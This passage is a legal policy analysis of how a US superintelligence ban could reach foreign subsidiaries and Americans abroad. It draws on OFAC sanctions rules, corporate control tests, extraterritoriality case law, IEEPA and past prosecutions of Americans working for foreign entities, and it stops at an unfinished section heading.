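These rules apply only to activities in US commerce, which is their biggest weakness for an AI ban. A subsidiary's purchases from an American seller count, but its dealings with foreigners usually do not, unless it acquires American goods or services for them. In an example from BIS, a subsidiary builds computers from foreign parts for a foreign customer. That sale is outside US commerce even if the subsidiary got its manufacturing technology from its American parent.

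If a ban had the same commerce requirement, a London subsidiary could use training methods it had learned from its Californian parent, rent British computers and sell the resulting model in Europe. Renting a data centre in Texas would create an American link, but lawyers might still argue about whether the link covered the whole training run, because the rules treat services for the subsidiary's own use as "ancillary". A drafter could avoid the argument by leaving out the commerce requirement and covering training anywhere.

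A US parent's instructions to its foreign subsidiary are in US commerce even when the subsidiary's own work is not. A parent in California would therefore have to avoid directing a forbidden training run, and also make sure that its London subsidiary complied whenever the subsidiary's work had an American link.

### Facilitation: Americans may not help

The Iran rules also forbid any US person, wherever located, to "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a foreign person's transaction if a US person could not lawfully carry it out. The American who helps is liable, whether that is the parent company, a director or an employee. This prohibition, section 560.208, applies whether or not the US person owns the foreign one. If an AI ban copied it, the California parent could not help either its London subsidiary or an unrelated lab in Abu Dhabi with work the ban forbids to US persons. But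 the prohibition would not itself make the London subsidiary liable.

An American parent cannot simply waive its own controls to let a foreign subsidiary do a forbidden deal. Suppose a London subsidiary has always needed its California parent's approval for training runs that cost more than $50 million. Under the Iran rules in the eCFR, dropping such a requirement so that a foreign affiliate can carry out a specific forbidden deal counts as facilitation. So does referring business to a foreign company because the American company cannot take it.

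Between January 2016 and June 2018, OFAC let American-owned foreign companies trade with Iran under a permit called General License H. Most Americans still could not take part in that trade, so OFAC had to explain how a parent and subsidiary could separate their work. OFAC let parents change their subsidiaries' policies so that Americans could recuse themselves. Covington's *US Treasury Department Publishes New Guidance on Iran Sanctions Relief* (2016) notes that OFAC recommended a "blanket recusal policy" for all Iranian business, because case-by-case recusal could count as facilitation.

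American parent companies could still manage a subsidiary's non-Iranian business, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Further Clarifies Iran Sanctions Relief Measures*. Willkie's *OFAC Provides First Significant Guidance on Iran Sanctions* (2016) explains that they could read reports on the subsidiary's Iranian deals but could not try to influence those deals. *General License H and US Owned Subsidiaries* adds that parent and subsidiary could share automated email and accounting systems, but an American employee could not enter data for the Iranian business. American technology still needed a separate licence.

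An AI lab would find it much harder than a manufacturer to separate restricted work from the rest of its business. A manufacturer can put its Iranian customers on a separate list, but a lab may use the same researchers, computers and base models for its ordinary products and its most advanced research. If a parent company in California kept supplying software and computing to its London subsidiary, it would be difficult to show that none of it had helped with the banned training run.

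Local law may also forbid an American executive to withdraw from such decisions. Gibson Dunn (2016) quotes OFAC's advice that, in such cases, the executive or employer should consult a lawyer or ask OFAC. OFAC did not offer a general exemption.

### The London lab under each formula

In the table, Congress has banned a particular training run and copied only one of the formulas into the law. The American directors are US citizens on the London company's board.

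| Question | Cuba | Iran subsidiary rule | Antiboycott | Facilitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May London keep training? | No | No | Yes, if the run is outside US commerce | Yes, without American help |
| May American directors vote for the run? | No | Risky, because they could be causing a violation | Not on California's instructions | No |
| May California send money, model weights or staff for it? | No | Any help could lead to a penalty if the run goes ahead | Only if the ban does not forbid assistance | No |
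| Does selling the lab end the duty? | Yes, if no American owns or controls it afterwards | Yes, for later conduct | Yes, once California has no control in fact | No, California still may not help it |

Combining the two rules would work best. The Iran subsidiary rule would give the California parent company a reason to stop the lab, and the facilitation ban would still apply to Americans if the parent lost control of the lab. Neither would stop a British researcher in California from resigning, moving home and joining the lab.

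Model weights need their own clause. The Iran rules exempt "information or informational materials", such as publications and films, and California might argue that a finished model qualifies. The argument would be weaker for a half-trained model, because the exemption covers only material that is "fully created and in existence". It also excludes exports of software subject to the Commerce Department's export rules. A ban could prevent the dispute by stating that the exemption never applies to the weights of a covered model.

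### Keeping a smaller stake

A California parent company might try to avoid the law by selling some of its shares in a foreign subsidiary while keeping its influence over it. Whether this worked would depend on how the law defines control.

| California's position in the London company | Cuba | Iran | Antiboycott |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent; a British partner holds the rest | Unclear, since the text gives no percentage | Covered | No presumption from the shares alone |
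| 30 percent; nobody else holds as much | Covered if California controls it | Covered if California has a board majority or controls decisions | Presumed covered |
| 10 percent, with an exclusive management contract | Probably covered | Probably covered | Presumed covered |

The antiboycott presumptions are the best protection against this kind of restructuring because the American company has to show that it lacks control. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to reconstruct who made decisions inside a British company from emails and witnesses that may be in London. In one of BIS's examples, three American companies each own 20 percent of a foreign company and regularly vote together, so BIS presumes that they control it. A superintelligence ban should also combine the stakes of owners who vote together.

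The US government's rules for screening foreign investment, which Hawley's S. 321 borrows, define control to include power held through a "dominant minority" of the votes, "whether or not exercised" (eCFR, *Control*). A parent company in California could not avoid that test by promising not to use its votes.

Even these tests might miss control that comes from supplying technology. A California company could sell all its shares in a London subsidiary and still decide what the London company trains, if it owned the base model that company depended on or supplied most of its computers. A drafter could presume that an exclusive contract for a model or computers gives the supplier control.

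Broad tests can also be unfair, because an owner with 30 percent may be unable to stop a run that the other shareholders support. Congress could require such an owner to vote against the run, withhold money and technology from it, and report it. It could penalize owners for the subsidiary's conduct only if they had the power to stop it.

### Selling the lab

To encourage companies to sell subsidiaries that did business with Iran, Congress let a parent avoid the Iran law's new penalties if it sold the subsidiary or stopped doing business with it by 6 February 2013, about six months after the act passed. Federal Register (2012) shows that OFAC also gave subsidiaries until 8 March 2013 to wind down their Iranian business, as long as no Americans took part.

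Selling the subsidiary made sense for the Iran sanctions because the American company would no longer profit from the trade. A sale would be a poor way to enforce a superintelligence ban, because a buyer in Riyadh could continue the work with the same researchers, computers and model weights.

Congress could forbid a California company to sell its London lab until the lab had stopped its training run and deleted the model's weights. It could also require government approval of the buyer, or allow a sale only to a company in a country with a comparable ban. The lab's staff could still resign and start again, but without the old lab's models and machines.

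### Moving the parent abroad

The California company could instead make an Irish company its new parent while keeping its headquarters in California. Under the Iran rules, the Irish company would probably still be a US person, because the definition includes "any person in the United States". Its lawyers might argue that only the California office was in the United States.

The Cuba formula's ownership clause covers subsidiaries of American individuals and of organisations formed under American law, but not those of a foreign company that merely operates in the United States. The London lab might therefore not be covered unless Americans controlled the Irish parent. This is uncertain because the Cuba rules' definition of a person within the United States has its own ownership clause, according to *OFAC cuba cacr 31 CFR 515.330*.

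The Iranian assets rules, which followed President Carter's 1979 emergency order, have better wording. The definition reprinted by CustomsMobile covers any organisation that a person "actually within the United States" owns or controls. The antiboycott rules also help because they treat a foreign company's permanent American office as an American company. If such an office still set the London lab's policies, the lab could remain under American control in fact.

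None of this wording would cover the company if its headquarters and executives left the United States too, although the rules for US persons would still apply to any American executives. The Iran rules forbid transactions with "the purpose of evading or avoiding" the sanctions, and a superintelligence ban could include a similar rule. But officials would have to prove that purpose, and the company could say it had moved to pay less tax.

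Congress could also apply the ban to any company that was American on the day the bill was introduced, and to its successors. That would formally close the gap, but the nationality principle gives little support for regulating a company that has become Irish in law and fact. Requiring a licence to move model weights and chips out of California would be easier to defend, because the company would still be on American territory when it needed the licence.

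## What courts have allowed Congress and presidents to do

If Congress wrote the Iran formula or the smallpox offence into a superintelligence ban, the first defendant abroad would probably argue that Congress did not mean the ban to apply there, and that the Constitution would not allow it to. The first argument often succeeds when a statute doesn't mention foreign conduct, but the second seldom succeeds for an American. The Third Circuit federal appeals court noted in *United States of America v. Corrigan Clay* (2025) that the Supreme Court has never struck down an act of Congress for exceeding its power over foreign commerce.

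A president who acted without Congress would have less authority, because the main emergency statute, IEEPA, covers only dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and it exempts information.

### How judges read a statute that is silent about place

The modern test comes from a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). Foreign investors had sued the bank in New York over shares they bought outside the United States, and pointed out that some of the alleged deception took place in Florida. American courts had long allowed such suits if enough of the fraud, or of its effects, occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court ended that practice. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* quotes Justice Scalia's rule: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none."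 All eight justices who took part ruled for the bank, although SCOTUSblog's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* records that two did not join Scalia's reasoning.

Courts now use a two-step test to decide whether a statutory provision applies abroad, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) restated in *Abitron v. Hetronic*. A judge first asks whether Congress has "affirmatively and unmistakably instructed" that the provision should cover foreign conduct. If so, it applies abroad. If not, the judge identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct or interest that concerned Congress, and uses it to decide whether the case is domestic.

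Congress has to make clear that a law applies abroad for each clause separately. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), European governments sued an American tobacco company under the federal racketeering law, alleging that it had helped to launder drug money. The Court held that the law's prohibitions cover some foreign conduct, because the law incorporates other crimes that expressly apply abroad. But four of the seven justices who took part found no clear sign that Congress had also extended the separate clause on private lawsuits, so private plaintiffs had to show an injury inside the United States. Congress should therefore put "wherever located" in a superintelligence ban's offence, its rule against circumvention and its civil penalties.

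*Abitron* concerned European companies that sold radio controls for construction equipment, mostly abroad, under an American company's trademarks. All nine justices agreed to throw out the lower court's ruling but split over the second step. Five held that a case is domestic only if the conduct relevant to the statute's focus happened in the United States. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Says Lanham Act Does Not Reach Extraterritorial Infringement* (2023), Justice Sotomayor and three others would have asked whether the sales were likely to confuse consumers in the United States, even if the sellers acted elsewhere.

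A ban that said only that "no person may develop or deploy" a superintelligence would fail the first step. The similar phrase "any person or entity" in the Sanders-Casar summary probably would too. Whether the ban applied would then depend on where the forbidden conduct took place.

| Conduct | Probable result |
| --- | --- |
| The engineer trains a model in London on a British lab's computers | Outside the ban |
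| The engineer sits in London but trains the model on machines in Texas | Inside the ban, because the training happens in Texas |
| A manager in California directs a training run in London | Disputed, since prosecutors could treat the manager's instructions as development |
| A British lab offers its finished system to customers in Ohio | Inside the ban on deployment |

Sotomayor's approach might bring the first case under the ban. If a judge decided that the ban's focus was danger to people in the United States, a London training run that created that danger could count as domestic. But only four justices took that approach, and lower courts must follow the five in the majority.

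Prosecutors would also cite *United States v. Bowman* (1922), an older exception for some crimes against the government. The defendants had plotted on a ship and in Rio de Janeiro to bill a US government shipping corporation for fuel oil it never received. The fraud statute did not mention foreign places, but the Court applied it anyway, reasoning that a government must be able to defend itself against fraud wherever it happens, especially when its own citizens commit it. The Court said that for crimes against private people, such as murder and burglary, Congress has to mention foreign places if it wants to cover them.

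Building a superintelligence in London does not fit this exception well. Prosecutors could argue that the system would endanger the government along with everyone else, but the same is true of many crimes outside the exception. In *United States v. Vilar* (2013), the federal appeals court in New York confined *Bowman* to laws that protect the government's right to defend itself and applied the ordinary presumption to a securities crime.

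### The engineer whom Title VII did not protect

Congress once made the mistake that a careless ban would repeat, and later corrected it. The mistake led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co* (1991). Ali Boureslan, a naturalised American born in Lebanon, joined an oil services company in Houston in 1979. A year later he moved, at his own request, to its parent company, Aramco, in Saudi Arabia. Both companies were Delaware corporations. Aramco dismissed him in 1984, and he sued under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, alleging that the companies had harassed and dismissed him because of his race, religion and national origin.

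Everyone in the case agreed that Congress could protect Americans working abroad, but they disagreed about whether it had done so in Title VII. The law covered employers in industries affecting commerce, including commerce "between a State and any place outside thereof". Boureslan argued that this included Saudi Arabia. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, called the phrase boilerplate and said it appeared in many statutes that no court had applied abroad. He wrote that if a merely plausible reading of such words were enough to overcome the presumption, little of it would remain.

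Boureslan's better argument rested on a clause that exempted employers from Title VII "with respect to the employment of aliens outside any State". He argued that Congress would hardly have needed to exempt the employment of foreigners abroad if the law did not apply there, so it must have meant to cover Americans abroad. Rehnquist replied that the clause did not distinguish American employers from foreign ones. On Boureslan's reading, a French company that employed an American in France would have to obey American discrimination law, and Rehnquist would not attribute that aim to Congress without clearer evidence.

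The majority also noted that Title VII lacked provisions Congress would probably have included in a law meant for foreign workplaces: a rule for conflicts with foreign law, a suitable provision on which court should hear a case from abroad, and power for the enforcement agency to subpoena witnesses overseas. That agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, believed the law applied abroad, but it had earlier taken a different position, and the majority gave its view little weight. If an AI ban did not say whether it applied abroad, a Department of Artificial Intelligence could not count on fixing the omission by regulation either, especially since the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024.

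Justice Marshall, joined by Justices Blackmun and Stevens, thought the majority had turned a modest presumption into a requirement that Congress use special words. Marshall would have considered all the evidence of what Congress wanted, including committee reports. According to the House report, the exemption for foreigners was meant to prevent conflicts with other countries' laws when American companies employed foreigners abroad. Marshall also argued that courts should need less proof when Congress regulates Americans overseas, because that intrudes less on other governments than regulating foreigners does. That argument would help the engineer's prosecutor, but later cases have followed the majority's stricter approach.

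Congress answered within eight months. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 changed Title VII in three ways, largely copying changes that Congress had made to the age discrimination law in 1984:

- The word "employee" now includes a US citizen who works in a foreign country.
- If an American employer controls a foreign company, courts presume that the employer itself committed the company's discrimination.
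- An employer has a defence if obeying Title VII would make it break the law of the country where the workplace is.

The amendment also listed what counts as control: connected operations, common management, centralised control of labour relations, and common ownership or financial control. It excluded foreign employers not under American control, such as the French company in Rehnquist's example.

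The change did not help Boureslan, because Congress did not apply it to earlier conduct. A similar delay would matter more under a superintelligence ban. If a court decided that the first version of the ban did not cover Americans abroad, Congress could amend it, but the Constitution would forbid punishing anyone for work that was lawful when they did it.

The conflict defence would protect AI companies less than it may appear to. British law allows the London subsidiary to train large models but does not order it to, so the subsidiary could obey both countries by stopping. A true conflict would arise only if Britain required the work to continue, perhaps through a blocking statute. But judges have sometimes defined foreign law broadly. In *Mahoney v. RFE/RL* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington excused an American broadcaster that had retired its Munich staff at 65, because a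 German labour contract required it and the staff's works council had refused exceptions. Congress could keep contracts made in the host country from defeating a ban by limiting the defence to statutes and court orders.

### Power over citizens who live abroad

When Congress makes clear that a law covers Americans abroad, they have little hope of arguing that US law cannot apply to them at all. *Blackmer v. United States* (1932) concerned Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France whom the government wanted as a witness in a corruption case. An American consul served him with subpoenas in Paris under a 1926 law that let courts summon citizens from abroad. When Blackmer ignored them, a judge held him in contempt and fined him $60,000, which the law allowed the government to collect from his American property.

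The Supreme Court upheld the fines. The Third Circuit quotes its reasoning that Blackmer "was bound by its laws made applicable to him in a foreign country". In other words, his citizenship kept him under American authority, and the only real question was whether Congress had chosen to use that authority.

In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), Florida had convicted a diver of taking sponges with forbidden equipment, possibly beyond the state's waters. The Court held that the United States may govern its citizens on the high seas and even in foreign countries, as long as this does not infringe the rights of other nations or their nationals. It held that Florida could do the same at sea where it had a legitimate interest. If a ban forced a lab with British shareholders to lose its staff, Britain could argue that the ban infringed those rights. That argument would be mainly diplomatic, because American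 judges follow a clear statute even when it conflicts with international law.

Neither ruling settles every criminal case, because Blackmer had disobeyed a direct summons from his own government and the diver was at sea. In *Clay*, the government argued that *Blackmer* gives Congress power over citizens anywhere because of their nationality alone, but it raised this only at oral argument, and the judges declined to decide it. The rulings also leave some doubt about the French citizen with American permanent residence, who owes the United States less allegiance than a citizen does.

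### Crimes abroad and the power over foreign commerce

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the most useful one here is the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Courts have mostly tested the limits of this power in cases about a 2003 law, section 2423(c), that punishes Americans who sexually abuse children abroad. The law covers people who travel in foreign commerce or live in another country, even if they paid nothing and had no criminal purpose when they left. Several defendants have argued that such abuse is not commerce.

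| Case | Appeals court | Conduct | Did the commerce power support the law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Clark* (2006) | Ninth Circuit | Paid, in Cambodia | Yes |
| *Pendleton* (2011) | Third Circuit | Unpaid, in Germany | Yes |
| *Bollinger* (2015) | Fourth Circuit | Non-commercial, in Haiti | Yes |
| *Park* (2019) | D.C. Circuit | Non-commercial, in Vietnam | Yes |
| *Rife* (2022) | Sixth Circuit | Unpaid, in Cambodia | No |
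| *Clay* (2025) | Third Circuit | Unpaid, in Haiti | Yes |

The courts that upheld the law gave different reasons. The Ninth Circuit took a "global, commonsense approach" and saw payment for sex as plainly commercial. The Fourth Circuit required only that the activity "demonstrably" affect foreign commerce. The defence's *Appellees Brief* (2019) in *Park* recounts that a trial judge dismissed the charges in February 2018. The D.C. Circuit later revived them.

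The Third Circuit's reasoning in *Clay* is the most useful for an AI ban because it relied on the stricter test that courts apply to commerce between American states. Under that test, Congress may regulate the channels of commerce, the things that move through them, and activities that, taken together, substantially affect commerce. Corrigan Clay's travel met the first part because he had gone back and forth repeatedly between Haiti and the United States, where he owned a rental property. For the last part, the judges compared the law to a federal ban on home-grown marijuana, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2005. Congress could ban marijuana that nobody sold because it was hard to tell apart from marijuana sold in a national market, and prosecutors similarly often cannot prove that a sex tourist paid.

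The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Rife* (Justia, 2022). Micky Rife, an American teacher, abused two girls in Cambodia years after moving there and offered nothing of value in return. The court refused to treat this as commerce with a foreign nation. It had already called the issue a "close call" in *United States v. al-Maliki* (Justia, 2015).

Several judges on other courts share its worry. Judge Ferguson, who dissented in *Clark*, objected that the law punishes conduct whose only link to travel is that the person travelled beforehand. If that is enough, Congress could have Americans prosecuted for any offence they commit abroad. Judge Porter agreed with the result in *Clay* but went further than the judges in *Rife* on this point, arguing that the clause gives Congress no power to regulate inside another country. The *Clay* majority replied that his reading would also invalidate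 federal laws against bribing foreign officials and counterfeiting dollars abroad.

The engineer's job in London is a much easier case than any of these because the lab pays a salary, buys chips on a world market, raises money from investors in several countries and hopes to sell its model to Americans. The Federal Docket notes that even the *Rife* judges distinguished commercial activity abroad, such as producing child pornography, from what Rife did. A prosecutor could fit the engineer's work within all but the narrowest reading of the clause.

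Some AI work would be harder to cover. An American volunteer in Lisbon might help to train an open model, unpaid and on borrowed computers. Prosecutors would then need the marijuana argument, that a ban with an exception for unpaid work would be easy to evade and would leave a large gap in the regulation of a huge industry. That argument looks strong, because a free model can replace a paid one. The travel theory would be harder to apply to an American engineer who was born in London and had never left, but the engineer's effect on the AI market would be the same wherever they were born. Congress could help prosecutors by recording these facts as findings in the statute, although the Third Circuit noted that courts do not require findings.

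The judges in *Clay* limited their reasoning to Americans and warned that regulating foreigners abroad would raise concerns about other nations' sovereignty. Yet in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed American antitrust claims against London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict insurance sold in the United States. Five justices saw no true conflict with British law, which permitted the reinsurers' conduct but didn't require it. Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, thought it unreasonable to apply American law to foreigners whom Britain already regulated. The London subsidiary would make Scalia's argument and probably lose if Congress had clearly named foreign subsidiaries.

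### What a treaty would add

The Sixth Circuit agreed with Rife's argument about commerce but upheld his conviction because the United States had joined an international protocol on the sexual exploitation of children, and Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty. The D.C. Circuit in *Park* also relied on the protocol, and so did the Third Circuit, according to the list of holdings in its *US v. Clay* (2025).

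This power comes from *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which concerned a treaty with Britain to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada. The Court held that Congress could pass a statute to enforce a valid treaty even if it might have lacked the power to pass the same law without one. A treaty on superintelligence would therefore give prosecutors a second justification in the volunteer's case. It would also give them one if the Supreme Court adopted Judge Porter's view of commerce. The justification would be strongest if the treaty required each member to regulate its own nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

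The best-known challenge to *Holland* also arose from that convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox. The Court avoided the constitutional issue by reading the statute to exclude such a local crime. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that Congress may pass laws to help make treaties but can carry them out only with powers it already has. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) observed that the court in *Rife* had invited the Supreme Court to reconsider both the treaty power and its broad reading of commerce. If the Supreme Court narrowed both, Congress would find it harder to regulate unpaid work abroad, though paid work would probably remain within its power.

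A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it would take longer than an ordinary law. Congress could regulate the engineer without waiting for a treaty.

In each of these cases, American officials were able to put the defendant on trial. Pendleton returned to the United States after a German prison released him, Rife went home to Kentucky, and Clay confessed to state and federal officers. Their appeals concerned whether the law was valid, not whether the government could have brought an unwilling defendant home. If the engineer stayed in London and Britain refused extradition, a Supreme Court ruling that the ban was constitutional would not bring the engineer to trial.

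### Fairness to the defendant

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law". Some appeals courts have read this as a limit on prosecutions for conduct abroad. In *United States v. Davis* (1990), which concerned a foreigner caught with drugs on a boat off California, the Ninth Circuit required a sufficient "nexus", or connection, between the defendant and the United States, so that the prosecution would not be arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. The Second Circuit later adopted a similar test. The First and Third Circuits have rejected a nexus requirement in cases about drug smuggling at sea.

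This dispute would not help the engineer, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Clark* that American citizenship alone is enough of a connection. The engineer's British colleague would have a stronger claim, particularly if the lab had no American owner, equipment or customers.

The colleague could also argue that they had no fair warning. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of foreign arms dealers who had agreed to sell missiles for use against Americans. The court held that fair warning did not require the dealers to know they were breaking American law, as long as they knew their conduct was criminal somewhere. A British researcher whose work was legal in Britain would have no such warning. A British ban or a widely adopted treaty would remove most of this objection.

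A foreign company sued in an American court can also object that the court lacks jurisdiction over it. For years, judges usually required the company to have had "minimum contacts" with the place where it was sued, a standard developed under the Fourteenth Amendment to keep American states from intruding on one another. In 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* that federal courts need not meet the same standard. American victims of terrorism had sued the organisation and the Palestinian Authority, relying on a 2019 law that treated certain conduct, including payments linked to attacks on Americans, as consent to be sued in the United States. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Fifth Amendment allows a more flexible approach because the federal government, unlike a state, has authority beyond the country's borders.

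The decision could help the government sue a foreign AI lab for civil penalties. Congress might, for example, treat training a banned model with smuggled American chips as consent to be sued in American courts. But the Court upheld a narrow law about attacks on Americans and did not decide how far such laws could go. The government had urged caution because other countries might respond by summoning Americans into their own courts. Howe reports for SCOTUSblog that Justice Thomas would have held that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit. Justice Gorsuch joined that view in part. A lab in Abu Dhabi with no American link could still argue that a law treating its ordinary research as consent went too far.

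### A president acting alone

A British lab's shares, computers and contracts would easily meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest. The London subsidiary's property would also meet it, because a company formed under English law is a foreign national even if Californians own it. After declaring an emergency, the president could probably order Americans not to invest in a named lab or provide services to it, much as existing sanctions do. The engineer would then have to resign or seek a licence.

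The statute is a poor basis for a domestic ban because a California company's training of a model in Texas with its own money and staff may involve no foreign interest. But judges have read "interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because the charity held them for the benefit of foreigners. The case could be closer for an American lab with foreign customers or lenders, but the government would have to show a foreign interest in the particular property or deal it wanted to control.

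Congress also exempted several subjects from the president's powers under IEEPA. One is ordinary travel, so the president could not use the act to forbid the engineer's flight to London. The most important exemption covers informational materials and also appears in the Iran rules. In 2020, President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, but two federal trial judges blocked the measures, finding that these would at least indirectly restrict the films, photographs and other material users shared. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, before an appeals court could settle the matter.

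A lab could make a similar argument about its research papers and published model weights, though less easily about secret weights. An engineer would also struggle to describe a full-time job running training experiments as merely exchanging information.

The Supreme Court narrowed the president's power under IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had used the act to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country, citing illegal drugs and trade deficits. The act lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. The Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

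The ruling leaves most sanctions intact. The majority described IEEPA's nine verbs as separate powers that a president may use to punish foreign actors or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. It expressly declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which noted that nobody in the case disputed a president's power to impose quotas or even total embargoes. Kavanaugh thought it illogical to allow an embargo but forbid a tariff. The odd result for AI is that a president could more safely, under the law, ban Americans' investments in a foreign lab than tax them.

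A worldwide ban on Americans' AI research would be riskier. Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise an extraordinary power. They noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs and that vast sums were at stake. No president has used it to stop Americans from building a whole category of technology in friendly countries either, and such a ban would also involve vast sums.

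But this part of Roberts's opinion had only three votes. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text, and the three dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs in this way. IEEPA contains the word "prohibit", so a president defending an AI ban would have better textual support than Trump had for tariffs. The outcome would depend on how the order was written, because an order against three named labs would resemble ordinary sanctions, while one against every large training run worldwide would look more like the tariffs.

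Even a valid order might not last, because the next president could end the emergency. Congress could avoid both that problem and the exemption for information by passing its own law. After the attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok failed, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

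Congress would still have to respect the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court allowed Congress to forbid Americans to give expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods. Six justices distinguished work coordinated with such a group from independent speech, while Justice Breyer and two others thought the government had not shown that peaceful advice would help terrorists. An AI lab is not a terrorist group, so the government would have to prove the danger of its research separately. Still, the distinction suggests that Congress could more easily forbid the engineer to work on the London lab's training run than to publish a paper the lab might read.

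## The enforcement record against people and companies abroad

The United States has punished people for nuclear consulting in China, hacking for the United Arab Emirates and giving a conference talk in North Korea. It has had more trouble bringing Daniel Duggan to trial. Duggan, a former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military pilots, has been in an Australian prison since 2022 while he fights extradition. Companies are easier to punish because an American parent has money and managers in the United States, even when the violation happened in Asia.

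An engineer who stayed in London would be harder to reach than any of them. Building advanced AI is legal in Britain, and in February 2025 Britain's Supreme Court made it harder for other countries to extradite people for things they did in Britain.

### Nuclear consulting in China

For about sixty years, nobody faced charges under section 57b, the part of the Atomic Energy Act that requires Americans to get permission before helping foreign nuclear programmes. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Nuclear secrets* (2016) reported that the first two people charged were Allen Ho, a naturalised American born in Taiwan, and Ching Ning Guey, one of his consultants. Ho had worked at the reactor maker Westinghouse in the 1980s. He later ran a consulting firm from his home in Delaware and recruited American nuclear engineers, many of them retired from Westinghouse, to advise a Chinese state-owned power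 company.

The consultants worked on civilian technology. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* lists small reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors and computer codes. Prosecutors argued that section 57b applied because power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. Ho's lawyer replied that these were ordinary business activities.

Ho was easy to arrest because he lived partly in the United States. He had "dual residency in Delaware and China", according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*. Federal agents arrested him in Georgia in April 2016, and a judge refused bail after prosecutors warned that Chinese operatives might help him leave the country. He faced up to life in prison because the indictment alleged that he meant to secure an advantage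 for China. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine.

Some of Ho's consultants did not realise the work might be illegal. Westinghouse had sold China reactors and much of the technology behind them, so several consultants assumed their advice was allowed too. A superintelligence ban that licensed some large training runs and outlawed others could similarly confuse engineers who moved from one lab to another.

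Investigators can also misunderstand technical work. The government accused a Temple University physicist of sending the design of a protected technology to China, then dropped the case after discovering that its agents had misread the document. Agents who had to decide whether an experiment was a step towards superintelligence could easily make similar mistakes.

### Hacking for the United Arab Emirates

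The enforcement case closest to that of an American engineer at an Abu Dhabi AI lab involved Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. The three had worked for American intelligence agencies or the military before becoming senior managers at DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates. Their unit, Project Raven, helped the Emirati government spy on its enemies, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

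Project Raven began under an American contractor, CyberPoint. In late 2015, the staff learned that DarkMatter would take over. Lawfare reports that CyberPoint told the three men they needed a new licence under the arms export rules on defense services. They continued without one. The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* adds that the men helped DarkMatter develop and use at least two hacking tools.

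In September 2021, the men admitted the facts and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges as long as the defendants keep certain promises. They agreed to cooperate with investigators and to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 over three years, and none of them went to prison. The agreement restricted their future work, according to HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*.

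The case shows that the government can punish Americans for using their skills at a foreign company. But prosecutors also accused the men of conspiring to commit computer fraud, which would have been a serious crime even without the rules on defense services. Prosecutors would have less to bargain with against an engineer whose only offence was training a model. Fines of this size would also be a weak deterrent if a rich lab agreed to pay them for its staff.

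### A conference talk in North Korea

Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who lived in Singapore, went to prison for much less work. In April 2019 he attended a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang, though the State Department had refused him permission, and discussed how North Korea might use the technology to avoid sanctions. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate IEEPA, the emergency powers statute behind most American sanctions.

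Griffith made the investigation easy by talking to the FBI about his trip. He also kept travelling to the United States, and agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November. Prosecutors therefore did not need Singapore's help. He pleaded guilty in 2021. A judge sentenced him in 2022 to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and later cut the term to 56 months.

Griffith's sentence was more than twice as long as Ho's, though Ho had recruited consultants for years and Griffith had given a talk. North Korea is under a near-total American embargo, while American companies can sell nuclear technology to China with permission. A judge might treat work at a British lab more leniently than what either man did.

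### The pilot in Australia

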